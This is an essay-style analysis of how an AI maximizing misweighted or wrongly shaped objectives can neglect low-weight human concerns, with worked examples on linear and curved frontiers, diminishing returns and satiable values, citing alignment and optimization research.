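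Omitting a concern can do more harm than misweighting it partly because omission can be a much larger error. For example, if a concern makes up half of what people value, omitting it is a larger error than getting its weight wrong by a tenth. But a weight can also be so low that the effect is almost the same as omitting the concern.

The concerns might also multiply rather than add. If true value is happiness multiplied by beauty, an AI that ignores beauty could leave no beauty, and therefore no value. An AI that also multiplied the two, but gave beauty less weight, would never choose zero beauty if it could have some of both, because zero beauty would make its own score zero.

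Finally, a concern might have no worst level, or an extremely bad one. In Neth's example with happiness plus beauty, the loss from omitting beauty keeps growing as the floor of beauty drops. An AI that weights happiness 10 to 1 over beauty loses the same 1.60 whether the floor is 0 or −10. It stops with beauty at 0.86, above either floor, because more happiness would then take too much beauty to be worthwhile even at those weights. This protection depends on each further gain in happiness taking more beauty than the last. If the AI could trade beauty for happiness at a constant rate of one for one, the same weights would lead it to reduce beauty to the floor.

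## When does a concern with a low weight get nothing?

A concern gets nothing when even the first unit of resources spent on it would add less to the AI's score than the last unit spent elsewhere. This depends as much on what resources can achieve as on the weights.

### Linear values and constant costs

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between two concerns, A and B, which it weights 0.9 and 0.1. Its values are linear, so every step in a given concern adds the same amount to the AI's score. One unit of resources always raises A by 1 step or B by 8 steps. A concern's yield is the number of steps it gains per unit.

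A unit spent on A adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the AI's score, and a unit spent on B adds 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Moving a unit from B to A always raises the score by 0.1, so the AI spends all its resources on the concern with the highest product of weight and yield, even if its lead is tiny.

People who weight A and B equally would put everything into B, for a true value of 800. The AI's choice has a true value of 100, so people lose 87.5 per cent of what they could have had. If B's yield were 10, its weight times its yield would be 1.0, and the same AI would put everything into B.

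| Yield of B | AI's products, A and B | AI's choice | True value | Best possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | All A | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.9 and 0.2 | All A | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.9 and 0.4 | All A | 100 | 400 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.9 and 0.8 | All A | 100 | 800 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 0.9 and 1.0 | All B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

The loss grows as the yield of B approaches 9, where the two products are equal, and disappears beyond that. This AI's proportions are wrong by a factor of nine, so the guarantee based on ratios ensures people at least a ninth of the best feasible value. A yield just below 9 leaves them with barely more than that. When values are linear and yields are constant, a reweighting can therefore produce almost the worst result its size allows.

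Changing the weights also has no effect until they cross a threshold. When the yield of B is 8, an AI that overvalues A sevenfold still puts everything into B, as people want. An AI that overvalues A ninefold puts everything into A, just as it would if it omitted B, and raising the factor to a million changes nothing further. An AI that omitted A would put everything into B, so in this case omitting A is harmless, while overvaluing it ninefold is disastrous.

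A small error in the weights can change which option gets everything only when people are nearly indifferent between the options. If putting everything into B is worth 10 per cent more to people than putting everything into A, an AI that overvalues A by a fifth will choose A, but people lose only 9 per cent of the value they could have had.

Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, give a similar example of a straight frontier, though they minimize the objectives and this AI maximizes them. The best point is at one end of the frontier when the first weight is larger and at the other end when the second is larger. When the weights are equal, every point ties. They also prove that, on any frontier with two objectives, different trade-offs tie for best at no more than countably many ratios of the weights, so a ratio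 picked at random would almost certainly not produce a tie.

Adjusting a linear AI's weights therefore can't make it prefer a balance on a straight frontier. It picks one end at every ratio of weights except one, and at that ratio a balance scores the same as either end. Klemenc and Scagliotti show that raising each cost to a power above 1 before weighting it moves the best point away from the ends, but this changes the form of the values.

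### Why the size of an error depends on units

The apparent size of an error depends on the units, because the weights do. If people measure B in units a hundredth as large and scale the weights to add up to one, their own weights change from 0.50 each to 0.990 for A and 0.010 for B. The AI's weights change from 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B to 0.999 and 0.001. The difference between people's weights and the AI's shrinks from 0.40 to less than 0.01 for each concern, but the AI still spends everything on A, and people still lose 87.5 per cent.

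The limit on loss based on the sum of the differences in weight avoids this problem by measuring each concern on a scale from its worst feasible level to its best. With 100 units of resources, A can range from 0 to 100 and B from 0 to 800. On that scale, people's weights are about 0.11 and 0.89, while the AI's are about 0.53 and 0.47, which shows the full size of the error.

One drawback of a scale based on what is feasible is that the weights change whenever the feasible range does. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right and want to average several. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who set each theory's scale by the best feasible future would then have had to give theories with unbounded value less than a billionth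 of their previous weight, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd. An AI that learns its weights from the range of outcomes people know today raises a similar question. If technology makes far more beauty possible, the AI's weight on beauty could apply to each unit of beauty or to the whole new range, and these could lead to different choices.

### Several limits on resources

Choosing the best outcome under linear values and linear limits is called linear programming. The lecture notes *LP Formulation and Geometry* give its fundamental theorem, which is that if there is an optimal solution, at least one corner of the feasible region is optimal. But a corner can still give every concern something.

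*Solutions of linear programs*, another set of notes, gives an example with two quantities that can't fall below zero. The first quantity plus twice the second can be at most 6, and the first can exceed the second by at most 3. Their sum is highest at the corner where the first is 4 and the second is 1. Suppose the first is happiness and the second is health. An AI that gave health no weight would still choose this corner, because it needs some health to raise happiness above 3.

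To reach its highest score, the AI never needs to fund more concerns than it has separate resource limits. With one shared budget, funding a single concern is always enough, even if the AI values a hundred. If the supply of land is fixed and money can't replace it, that adds a second limit, so the AI may still fund a second concern. An AI that was very good at substituting one resource for another would have fewer such limits, and might drop concerns that a less capable AI had kept.

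### Curved frontiers

Raising the level of a concern often takes more resources the higher the level already is. In the recommender example, where the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100, the frontier for any two concerns is an arc, and the first bit of each concern takes almost no resources. An AI with linear values gets its highest score when the levels are proportional to its weights, so every concern with a positive weight gets something, however low the weight is.

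A concern with a low weight may get very little. Suppose people weight the four concerns equally but the AI weights them 10 to 1 to 1 to 1. The squares of these weights add up to 103, so the AI scales the levels down slightly to fit the budget of 100. The favoured concern ends up at 9.85 and each of the others at 0.99, for a true value of 12.8 out of a possible 20. That is as bad as wasting 59 per cent of the budget. Omitting two of the concerns left a true value of 14.1, which was as bad as wasting half. An AI that has all four concerns can therefore do more damage than one that lacks two of them.

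The frontier becomes more or less curved if the limit uses a power other than the square, and it is straight at a power of 1. The table shows the results for two concerns that people weight equally but the AI weights 2 to 1 in favour of A.

| Power in the limit | Level of B as a share of A | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.1% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 8.3% |
| 1.1 | 0.1% | 6.1% |
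| 1 | 0% | 0% |

As the frontier flattens, even a twofold error leaves B with almost nothing. But the loss in true value stays below 10 per cent, and it is zero on the straight frontier because every split has the same true value. People who wanted a balance would lose much more in the last two rows.

Some curved frontiers also have a threshold weight below which a concern gets nothing. In Neth's example, happiness *x* and beauty *y* are limited so that 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20. When there is no beauty, 2^*y* is 1 and 2^*x* is 19, so giving up a little happiness yields 19 times as much beauty. An AI that weights happiness 10 to 1 over beauty would accept that trade, but one that weights it 20 to 1 would refuse and end up with the same outcome as an AI that omits beauty.

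Frontiers can also bend inward, when half the resources achieve less than half the result. For example, a budget that could buy either a telescope or a concert hall may buy neither if it is split in half. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) reports that, on such a frontier, a weighted sum selects only the endpoints and switches between them as the weights change. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns more generally that weighted sums tend towards extreme solutions and are problematic when nobody knows the shape of the frontier in advance.

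Correcting the weights doesn't help in such cases. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on designing structures, gives an example in which no set of weights reaches some parts of the Pareto frontier. If people want a modest telescope and a modest concert hall, an AI that maximizes a weighted sum of values may never choose that compromise, because the error is in the form of its values.

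### Would frontiers flatten at very large scale?

Producing more of something often takes more resources per unit, for example because farmers use the best land first. An AI that could build across many star systems might avoid this by copying. A thousand identical settlements would produce a thousand times as much happiness as one, using a thousand times the resources.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this reasoning to values that are linear in resources. At a large enough scale, each parcel of resources contributes to the total independently of the others. Some arrangement must then produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. They suggest this arrangement might be the size of a planet, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so there could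 be an enormous number of copies.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes how maximizing total wellbeing similarly implies making as many copies as possible of whichever digital mind scores best. MacAskill has since proposed "saturationism", a nonlinear view under which value stops accumulating once there are enough similar lives.

If an AI fills the universe with copies of one arrangement, a low-weight concern gets nothing only if that arrangement leaves it out, because the whole future has the same proportions as the arrangement. Suppose the same resources can build a settlement with 1 unit of happiness, 1 unit of beauty, or 0.7 units of each. People who weight happiness and beauty equally prefer the mixed design, which they score at 1.4, to the others, which they score at 1. An AI that weights happiness 2 to 1 over beauty also prefers the mixed design, which it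 scores at 2.1, to the happiness-only design, which it scores at 2. An AI that weights happiness 10 to 1 scores the mixed design at 7.7 and the happiness-only design at 10, so it fills the universe with settlements that have no beauty.

The result would be different if designers could trade happiness for beauty smoothly within each settlement. Along an arc like the one in the recommender example, the 10-to-1 AI would choose about 0.995 of happiness and 0.1 of beauty. Even with a trillion settlements, each would contain a little beauty, because adding settlements makes the frontier larger without making it flatter.

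So frontiers flatten only when resources that serve one concern do little for the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect this to become more common. Three theories of wellbeing value, respectively, good experiences, satisfied desires, and a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. They make fairly similar recommendations today because money, education and health usually improve wellbeing according to all three. A civilization that could design new kinds of beings, however, could make some that were blissful but had no knowledge or friends. If separating concerns in this way also produces more of what each one values per unit of resources, a powerful AI would have a flatter frontier than people do now.

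Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few ways of using resources are far better than nearly all the others. They cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On this view, a future would usually have to use its resources in one of these few ways to be "mostly great", which they define as having at least half the value of the best feasible future.

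A pure reweighting may still hit this narrow target. If no concern's proportion is wrong by more than a factor of two, the ratio-based guarantee secures at least half of the best feasible value, however fat the tails are. An AI with a slightly different idea of happiness has no such guarantee, and might copy an arrangement that people value very little. But Moorhouse and MacAskill set zero value at human extinction rather than at the worst feasible level of every concern, so a future that meets the guarantee could still fall short of "mostly great".

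### The worst that a tradeoff proxy can do

Cross and colleagues ask how bad the result could be if an AI maximizes a tradeoff proxy, a score that rises with every concern but may trade them off wrongly. They call a score *η*-catastrophic if expected true value ends up at *η* or lower as optimizing power rises without limit, regardless of the starting probabilities and the optimizer. They prove (Theorem 6.1) that when the feasible levels of the concerns are bounded, an *η*-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier has a true value of *η* or less.

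One half of the proof is short. The outcome with the highest score under a tradeoff proxy is always on the frontier, so if its true value is *η* or less, the frontier contains a point with a true value of *η* or less.

For the other half, Cross and colleagues pick any point on the frontier and construct a score that is highest there. Every other feasible outcome has less of at least one concern than the chosen point, so an AI that scored outcomes only by their largest shortfall from that point would choose it. This score doesn't quite qualify as a tradeoff proxy, because raising a concern other than the one with the largest shortfall leaves it unchanged. Cross and colleagues adjust the score slightly so that it rises whenever any concern does and is still highest at the chosen point.

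The tradeoff proxy that sacrifices all customer satisfaction in the restaurant example may not be a weighted sum. Suppose the amounts of two concerns, A and B, are *a* and *b*, and *a*² + *b*² can be at most 100. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum would choose at least a little B if B had any positive weight. But a score of *a* + *b*³/1,000 also rises with both concerns, and it is highest when *a* is 10 and *b* is 0, because adding a little B raises the score by less than the loss of A lowers it. An AI that maximizes this score has values of the wrong form as well as the wrong proportions.

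Wrong weights alone can still lead to the worst feasible outcome. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a rhombus-shaped feasible region. For example, suppose its corners, written as amounts (*a*, *b*) of A and B, are (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4). People value *a* + 3*b*, while the AI values 3*a* + *b*. The AI therefore chooses (10, 0), which people value at 10, less than any other feasible point.

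| Corner | True value | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 30 | 10 |
| (6, 6) | 24 | 24 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 30 |

The AI chooses (10, 0), the worst outcome in the region for people. Cross and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the region contains a point that can't be compared with any other, meaning that every other feasible outcome has more of one concern and less of another. They consider such regions possible but not very natural. In this rhombus, for instance, nobody can waste resources and end up with nothing. If (0, 0) were feasible, it would be worse for people than the AI's choice, and no AI that valued both concerns would choose it. Even in the rhombus, people get a third of the best feasible value, so the worst feasible outcome isn't always close to worthless.

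Cross and colleagues also study scores that match people's for most outcomes. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches. People score letting both trains go straight at 0.9 and a crash at 0. The AI's scores match people's for three of the four outcomes, but it scores the crash at 1, so it causes the crash. Reweighting could not produce this error if the concerns were each train's safe and prompt arrival, because going straight is best for both trains and an AI would choose it under any positive weights. The change of sign in *Formalizing the fragility of values* is not a reweighting either, because it makes the score fall as the concerns are better met.

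Theorem 6.1 also puts no limit on how far the AI's score may be from people's values. A score with weights of a million to one counts as a tradeoff proxy, and so does one with weights of 11 to 9. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the limit on losses from small errors. It describes the worst that could happen if training guaranteed only that the AI cared about all the right things.

How often training would produce a bad tradeoff proxy is a separate question. Cross and colleagues consider assuming that training favours simple scores, but the probability of any particular score would then depend heavily on the language used to measure simplicity. For linear values, the answer depends partly on the shape of the frontier. No set of positive weights leaves a concern with nothing on an arc like the one in the recommender example, but nearly every set does on a straight frontier, although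 people may lose little. With yields of 1 for A and 8 for B, if the AI's weight on A were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and B had the rest, the AI would choose A, the worse option for people, only when its weight on A exceeded 8/9, a chance of one in nine.

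## How far do diminishing returns protect a low-weight concern?

A curved frontier protects a low-weight concern because providing the first bit of it takes few resources. Diminishing returns in the values themselves have a similar effect, even when resources raise every concern at a constant rate, because the first bit of a concern counts for more than later bits. How much a low-weight concern gets depends on how quickly returns diminish.

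### The split between two concerns

Suppose again that an AI has 100 units to divide between A and B, that each unit raises the concern it is spent on by one step, and that the AI weights A 10 to 1 over B. Suppose also that when a concern already has *x* units, one more unit adds the concern's weight times *x*^(−*g*) to the score. Returns diminish faster when *g* is larger.

At *g* = 0, value is linear in resources. At *g* = 1/2, value grows with the square root of resources, so doubling the value takes four times the resources. At *g* = 1, value is logarithmic, and each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. At *g* = 2, value approaches a ceiling as resources grow. Economists' estimates of *g* for people's own spending are mostly slightly above 1, though they may be weak evidence of how people would value happiness or beauty on a cosmic scale.

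The AI's split is best when one more unit would add the same amount to its score in either concern. If A has *a* units and B has *b*, then 10 × *a*^(−*g*) = *b*^(−*g*), so *a*/*b* = 10^(1/*g*). In general, the ratio of resources equals the ratio of weights raised to the power 1/*g*. A tenfold difference in weight therefore becomes roughly a threefold difference in resources at *g* = 2, where the power is 1/2, and a ten-billionfold difference at *g* = 0.1, where the power is 10.

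The table gives the results when people have the same *g* as the AI but weight A and B equally. Both losses are resource-equivalent.

| *g* | B's share of resources | Loss from reweighting | Loss from omitting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | One part in ten billion | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 1/2 | 0.99% | 40% | 50% |
| 3/4 | 4.4% | 45% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 42.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 24% | 27% | 100% |

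At *g* = 1/2, the AI gives A 99.01 units and B 0.99. The square roots of these amounts are 9.950 and 0.995, and people score the outcome at their sum, 10.945. An ideal planner with *T* units would split them evenly and score 2√(*T*/2) = √(2*T*). This equals 10.945 when *T* is 59.9, so the reweighting is as bad as wasting about 40 of the 100 units. If the AI omits B, A gets everything and people score the outcome at 10, which the planner could match with 50 units.

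At *g* = 1, the AI gives A 90.91 units and B 9.09. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the amounts, and the product is 826. An ideal planner would split *T* units evenly, for a product of (*T*/2)², which equals 826 when *T* is 57.5. The loss is therefore 42.5 per cent of the original 100 units. If the AI omits B, the product is zero, and an ideal planner with any resources would do better.

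When values are close to linear, reweighting a value does nearly as much harm as omitting it. At *g* = 0.1, people lose as much as they would if the AI didn't care about B at all, to within rounding error. The losses diverge as *g* approaches 1, where omission loses everything and a tenfold reweighting loses less than half. The loss from reweighting peaks at about 45 per cent at intermediate values of *g*, because people hardly mind a lopsided split when returns diminish slowly, and the AI doesn't choose one when they diminish quickly.

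Logarithmic values also remove the sensitivity to yields that lets a linear AI abandon a concern abruptly. If one unit of resources raised B by 8 steps instead of 1, the logarithm of B's level would only increase by a constant. Each further unit would add as much to the logarithm as it did at the lower yield, so B would still get 9.1 per cent of the resources.

### Never zero, but sometimes close to it

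For any *g* above zero, *x*^(−*g*) grows without limit as *x* approaches zero. If B had nothing, the first sliver of resources would therefore add more to the AI's score if spent on B than on A, even if the AI weighted A a million to one. This unlimited growth near zero is one of the Inada conditions, which Ken-Ichi Inada introduced in 1963. Economists assume them in growth models partly to rule out corner solutions.

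The condition guarantees B some resources, but they may be very few. At *g* = 0.1, B would get two of the 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill think are within reach. That is a vast amount by present standards, but a tiny fraction of the ten billion that people would have chosen for B. Increasing total resources doesn't change B's share, because the total does not appear in the formula.

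*When Goodharting is optimal*, an online essay, describes a robot that earns reward for each turn it spends on one of two squares but doesn't know which. It gives the left square a 50.1 per cent chance of being correct. If every turn on the correct square earns the same reward, the robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever. If the reward for the next turn on the correct square is instead 1/(log *n* + 1) after *n* turns there, the best policy is to keep returning to both squares, as long as neither has a zero chance of being correct.

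The robot can keep returning to the right forever and still do so very rarely. Suppose it weighted left 10 to 1 over right. Ignoring travel time and any preference for earlier rewards, and using natural logarithms, it would have no reason to spend a third turn on the right until it had spent about 8 million on the left. These returns diminish more and more slowly. Going from one million turns to two million lowers the value of the next turn by less than 5 per cent, whereas it would halve that value if total value grew logarithmically.

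Returns can also diminish quickly without meeting the Inada condition. For example, the value of a concern could be the logarithm of 1 + *x*, as if each concern started with one unit that nobody could take away. The first small amount spent on B then adds only limited value per unit, and an AI with 100 units gives B nothing if it weights A more than 101 to 1. With 10,000 units the threshold rises to 10,001 to 1, so an AI with more resources neglects fewer concerns. With 100 units, people lose 82 per cent if B is omitted. The total loss in the last two rows of the table therefore depends on the assumption that nothing could compensate people for having no B at all.

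### When the AI's values and people's values level off differently

So far the AI and the people have had the same *g*, and only the weights were wrong. The AI might instead have the wrong *g*, which is an error of form. If each *g* is either linear or logarithmic, there are four combinations of the AI's *g* and the people's. For each combination, the table shows the largest resource-equivalent loss that any difference in yield between A and B could cause, assuming people weight A and B equally.

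| AI's values | People's values | AI's weights 51 to 49 | AI's weights 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 0.02% | 42.5% |
| Linear | Linear | 3.9% | 90% |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 51% | 91% |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 100% | 100% |

The top two rows are pure reweightings. In both, the loss is small when the weights are nearly correct, because a linear AI then picks the wrong concern only when people are nearly indifferent.

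In the third row, people want everything to go to one concern, but the logarithmic AI gives each concern a share equal to its weight. As a result, people get at least 49 per cent of the best possible value in one column and 9 per cent in the other.

The worst case is a linear AI that serves people with logarithmic values. At equal yields, it puts all 100 units into A even if the weights are 51 to 49, and people who need some of both lose everything. Better weights would not help, because even with exactly equal weights, the smallest difference in yield would send all the resources to one of them. The more alarming versions of the claim that a low weight is as bad as none rely on this combination, and nearly all of the damage comes from the AI's values being linear.

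A milder error of form mostly magnifies any error in the weights. In the next table, people's values stay logarithmic and the yields stay equal, while the AI's *g* varies.

| AI's *g* | AI's weights 51 to 49 | AI's weights 2 to 1 | AI's weights 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 5.7% | 42.5% |
| 1/2 | 0.08% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Slightly wrong weights are fairly harmless until the AI's values are very nearly linear. But a low *g* also magnifies differences in what a unit of resources yields. Suppose the AI has *g* = 0.1 and exactly the right weights, and a unit of resources raises A by twice as many steps as B. The AI then gives A 512 times as many resources as B. People with logarithmic values would still want an even split, and for them the AI's split is as bad as losing 91 per cent of the resources.

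### Which error is training more likely to produce?

There is some reason to expect weights to be easier to learn than the form of the values. Suppose people have logarithmic values and that A and B both stand at 100 units today. A linear AI with equal weights nearly agrees with them about small trades. It is indifferent to moving 5 units from B to A, which people consider about as bad as losing a quarter of a unit. Training would need very precise examples to detect a disagreement that small, yet the AI would also be indifferent to moving all 100 units, which people would consider infinitely bad. Everyday choices contain plenty of information about how people trade one thing for another at present levels, but much less about how they would at levels nobody has seen.

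Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it a numerical reward after each action, may also push towards linear values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied the standard setting, in which the reward depends only on the current state and action, and the system maximizes total reward over time, with later rewards discounted. They proved that if a single reward of this kind can express a way of combining several objectives, so can a weighted sum of the objectives' own rewards. They also proved that, at the discount rates people normally use, no such reward has a total equal to the logarithm, or a power, of another reward's total. A designer can only rescale the total or add a constant to it.

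Diminishing returns depend on how much the system has already earned. Suppose each action earns one unit of either A or B, and the designer wants the system to raise whichever total is lower. The right action depends on both totals so far, and a reward that depends only on the present state can't take them into account.

These theorems have exceptions. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every possible policy correctly, not just to rank the best policy first. They also note that applying a nonlinear function to the total can be possible in an environment where only one path leads to each state, since the state then reveals the history. A designer could also reward the system for the logarithm of the amount of beauty that currently exists, if the state includes it. Linear totals are therefore a default that careful design can avoid, but Skalse and Abate point out that most methods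 for learning rewards from human data fit rewards of this kind.

Designers who want diminishing returns also have to find the right rate. *When Goodharting is optimal* concludes that they should explicitly build diminishing returns into the learning process. A commenter replied that the exact shape of the curve might be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate could cause a milder version of the same problem. The commenter added that if designers averaged over the possible curves, those with slowly diminishing returns might dominate the average.

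The last worry is serious. Suppose an AI weights A 10 to 1 over B and is 99 per cent sure that value is logarithmic in both, with a 1 per cent chance that each unit always adds 1. Averaging the two, a concern with *x* units gains 0.99/*x* + 0.01 from the next one, before weighting. Once A has many units, its next unit adds about 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the score. B's next unit adds less than that once B has 11 units, so B never gets more than 11. If the AI were sure that value is logarithmic, it would give B 90,909 units from a budget of a million. The remedy suggested in the discussion was to rescale the candidate value functions before averaging them, so that those whose returns diminish slowly or not at all don't dominate.

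Language models learn a good deal about human values from text before any reward is involved, and some models seem to value things with diminishing returns. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked GPT-4o and other models to choose between pairs of outcomes, including different numbers of lives in different countries. Logarithmic curves often fitted the models' preferences over quantities very closely, although the researchers dropped cases where the fit was poor. The relative weights were much stranger, with GPT-4o's choices implying that it would give up about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life.

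A logarithmic curve counts going from 10 lives to 100 as exactly as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so I would be wary of calling this reweighting sensible for lives, even if it looks so at first.

The experiment also leaves open how GPT-4o would divide resources, because each outcome contained only one kind of good, and two different rules for valuing mixed outcomes fit its answers. If the value of a mixed outcome is the sum of two equally steep logarithms, the tenfold exchange rate doesn't affect the split, since multiplying a quantity by ten only adds a constant to its logarithm. If the value is the logarithm of a weighted total in which an American life counts a tenth as much as a Japanese one, the model would put everything into Japanese lives.

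*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) uses a method that can separate the two kinds of error. It fits models' ratings of gains and losses with one number for scale, which corresponds to a weight, and another for curvature, which corresponds to 1 − *g*.

Curvature can also be looked for in attitudes to risk. In an example from Skalse and Abate, someone for whom a second million dollars matters less than the first will take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2 million. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. All twelve were risk averse, to differing degrees, which counts against linear values for money. But they assumed a quadratic form and estimated a single number for risk aversion, so their result doesn't show which curve the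 models follow. They also found that changing an option's position in the menu, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one option to another, though the ranking was fairly stable. Curvature depends on the strength of preferences, which they measured less reliably than the ranking.

Models that answer single questions as if returns diminish may not act that way over a long task. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on several simple simulations of 100 steps each. In one, the model divides up to 10 units per step between two totals that start at 110 and 120. It sees a separate logarithmic reward for each total and a penalty when the totals diverge. Ending with the totals equal earns about 337 in logarithmic rewards over the whole run, while putting everything into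 the first total earns about 232 before the penalty.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that the models in their simulations often behaved sensibly for many steps, then began maximizing one objective and ignoring the rest. An agent with linear values would behave this way, even though the rewards in the simulations were visibly curved. This is weak evidence about the models' values, because some runs went well throughout, the researchers identified the patterns partly by reading logs, and they suggest that a habit of repeating past actions may explain some of the failures. Larger and newer models might not have this habit.

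Developers can also train for a particular form of diminishing returns. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched them closely. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to act as if it were always in their context. They wanted misaligned AIs to be willing to cooperate in return for small payments. The models were trained to value *x* dollars at −*e*^(−0.01*x*). An agent with these values takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a sure $5.

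If an AI valued two concerns, A and B, by this formula and gave A 10 times the weight of B, it would spend the first $230 on A and split the rest evenly. B would get nothing if the AI had $100 to spend, but almost half if it had $1 million. The right form of diminishing returns could therefore make even a large error in the weights trivial for a rich AI, provided that people's values had the same form.

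The trained character did not carry over evenly to new situations. In the two Gemma models, it transferred well from money to computing time, but less well to saving lives. The larger model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. Dhoot and colleagues also tested models trained directly on worked examples of risk-averse choices. When given a budget to allocate freely instead of a menu of options, those models often put all of it on the gamble.

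## Which concerns can be fully satisfied, and which always want more?

When two concerns level off in the same way, a rich AI can weight them very differently and still give each a lot. But human concerns probably level off in different ways. Some are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies them fully or almost fully. Keeping a species of frog alive, for example, takes some ponds and a few wardens, and a thousand times as much money would hardly improve on that. Other concerns, such as total happiness and relative status, are insatiable. Total happiness could keep growing as long as there were resources to support more happy beings, and two people who each want to outrank the other can spend any amount without both succeeding.

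### Cheap concerns in a rich economy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call values "resource-satiable" if a small part of a very large economy could satisfy them. In one of their examples, 5 per cent of output pays every person $40,000 a year and provides excellent health care. With the population of 2018, world output would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings, to make this possible.

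In such an economy, the difference between a little generosity and none matters more than the difference between a little and a lot. A poor state that gives away 0.1 per cent of its income achieves hardly more than if it gave nothing. But if a state is so rich that 0.1 per cent would give everyone in the world an excellent life, going from nothing to 0.1 per cent matters far more than going from 0.1 to 10. Bostrom and his co-authors also describe a planner who cares mostly about consumers' wish for cheap meat and slightly about animal welfare. She allows factory farming while the economy is small, but discourages it once the economy is rich enough, provided that she cares about animals "at least a tiny little bit". They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

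They apply the idea to values that nobody directly opposes and that compete with stronger values only for resources. Status is not such a value, because one person can gain it only if someone else loses it, however rich everyone becomes.

The planner's change of policy also depends on her main concern having diminishing returns. Suppose each of the first 10 units spent on animal welfare raises her score by 0.001, further units add nothing, and the value of meat is the natural logarithm of the units spent on it. With 100 units, she spends everything on meat, because even the last unit adds about 0.01. Once meat has 1,000 units, another unit adds less than 0.001, so the next 10 units go to the animals. If she cared a tenth as much about animals, they would get nothing until meat had 10,000 units. If every unit of meat instead added 1 to her score, she would never spend anything on animals.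 Diminishing returns are a sensible assumption for a human planner, because people can eat only so much meat. But an AI whose top concern is linear would behave like the planner who never changes her policy.

### Three ways for value to level off

The value of a concern can reach a plateau, beyond which more resources add nothing. It can also keep rising towards a ceiling it never reaches, or rise without limit, but more and more slowly. The table gives one example of each, where *x* is the number of units of resources spent.

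| Curve | Formula | Value at 10 units | At 1,000 units | At 1 million units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard plateau | *x*/10, up to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising towards a ceiling | *x*/(*x* + 10) | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.99999 |
| Slowing, with no ceiling | ln(1 + *x*/10) | 0.69 | 4.62 | 11.5 |

Suppose an AI divides a billion units among three concerns, one for each of these curves, and a fourth, linear concern that adds 0.001 to the AI's score per unit. It gives units to each curved concern until another unit would add less than 0.001. The concern with the plateau gets 10 units, the one with the ceiling gets 90, and the one without a ceiling gets 990. The linear concern gets the other 999,998,910. Even the concern without a ceiling is therefore satiable in practice when it competes with a linear one.

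Without the linear concern, nearly everything would go to the concern with no ceiling. The one with a ceiling would get about 100,000 units, and the one with a plateau would still get 10. So whether a concern counts as insatiable depends partly on what else the AI cares about.

A concern that needs few resources to be satisfied may still receive none. On all three curves, the first small amount of resources adds value at a rate of 0.1 per unit. If the linear concern added more than 0.1 per unit, the AI would give the other three concerns nothing, whether it had a hundred units or a billion.

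### A linear concern and a logarithmic one

A plain logarithm avoids this problem, because the first small amount of resources adds more value per unit than it would under any linear concern. Suppose people value *a* + 5 ln *b*, where *a* and *b* are the units that go to A and B. Another unit of A always adds 1, and another unit of B adds 5/*b*. The two are equal when *b* is 5, so the ideal allocation gives B 5 units and A the rest, whether the total is 100 units or a billion.

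Now suppose the AI has the right form but uses 0.5 in place of 5. It stops funding B at 0.5 units, 90 per cent less than before. A gains 4.5 units, while B's contribution to true value falls by 5 ln 10, or about 11.5. People lose about 7 units of value, equivalent to wasting 7 units of resources. That is 7 per cent of a budget of 100, but only seven billionths of a budget of a billion.

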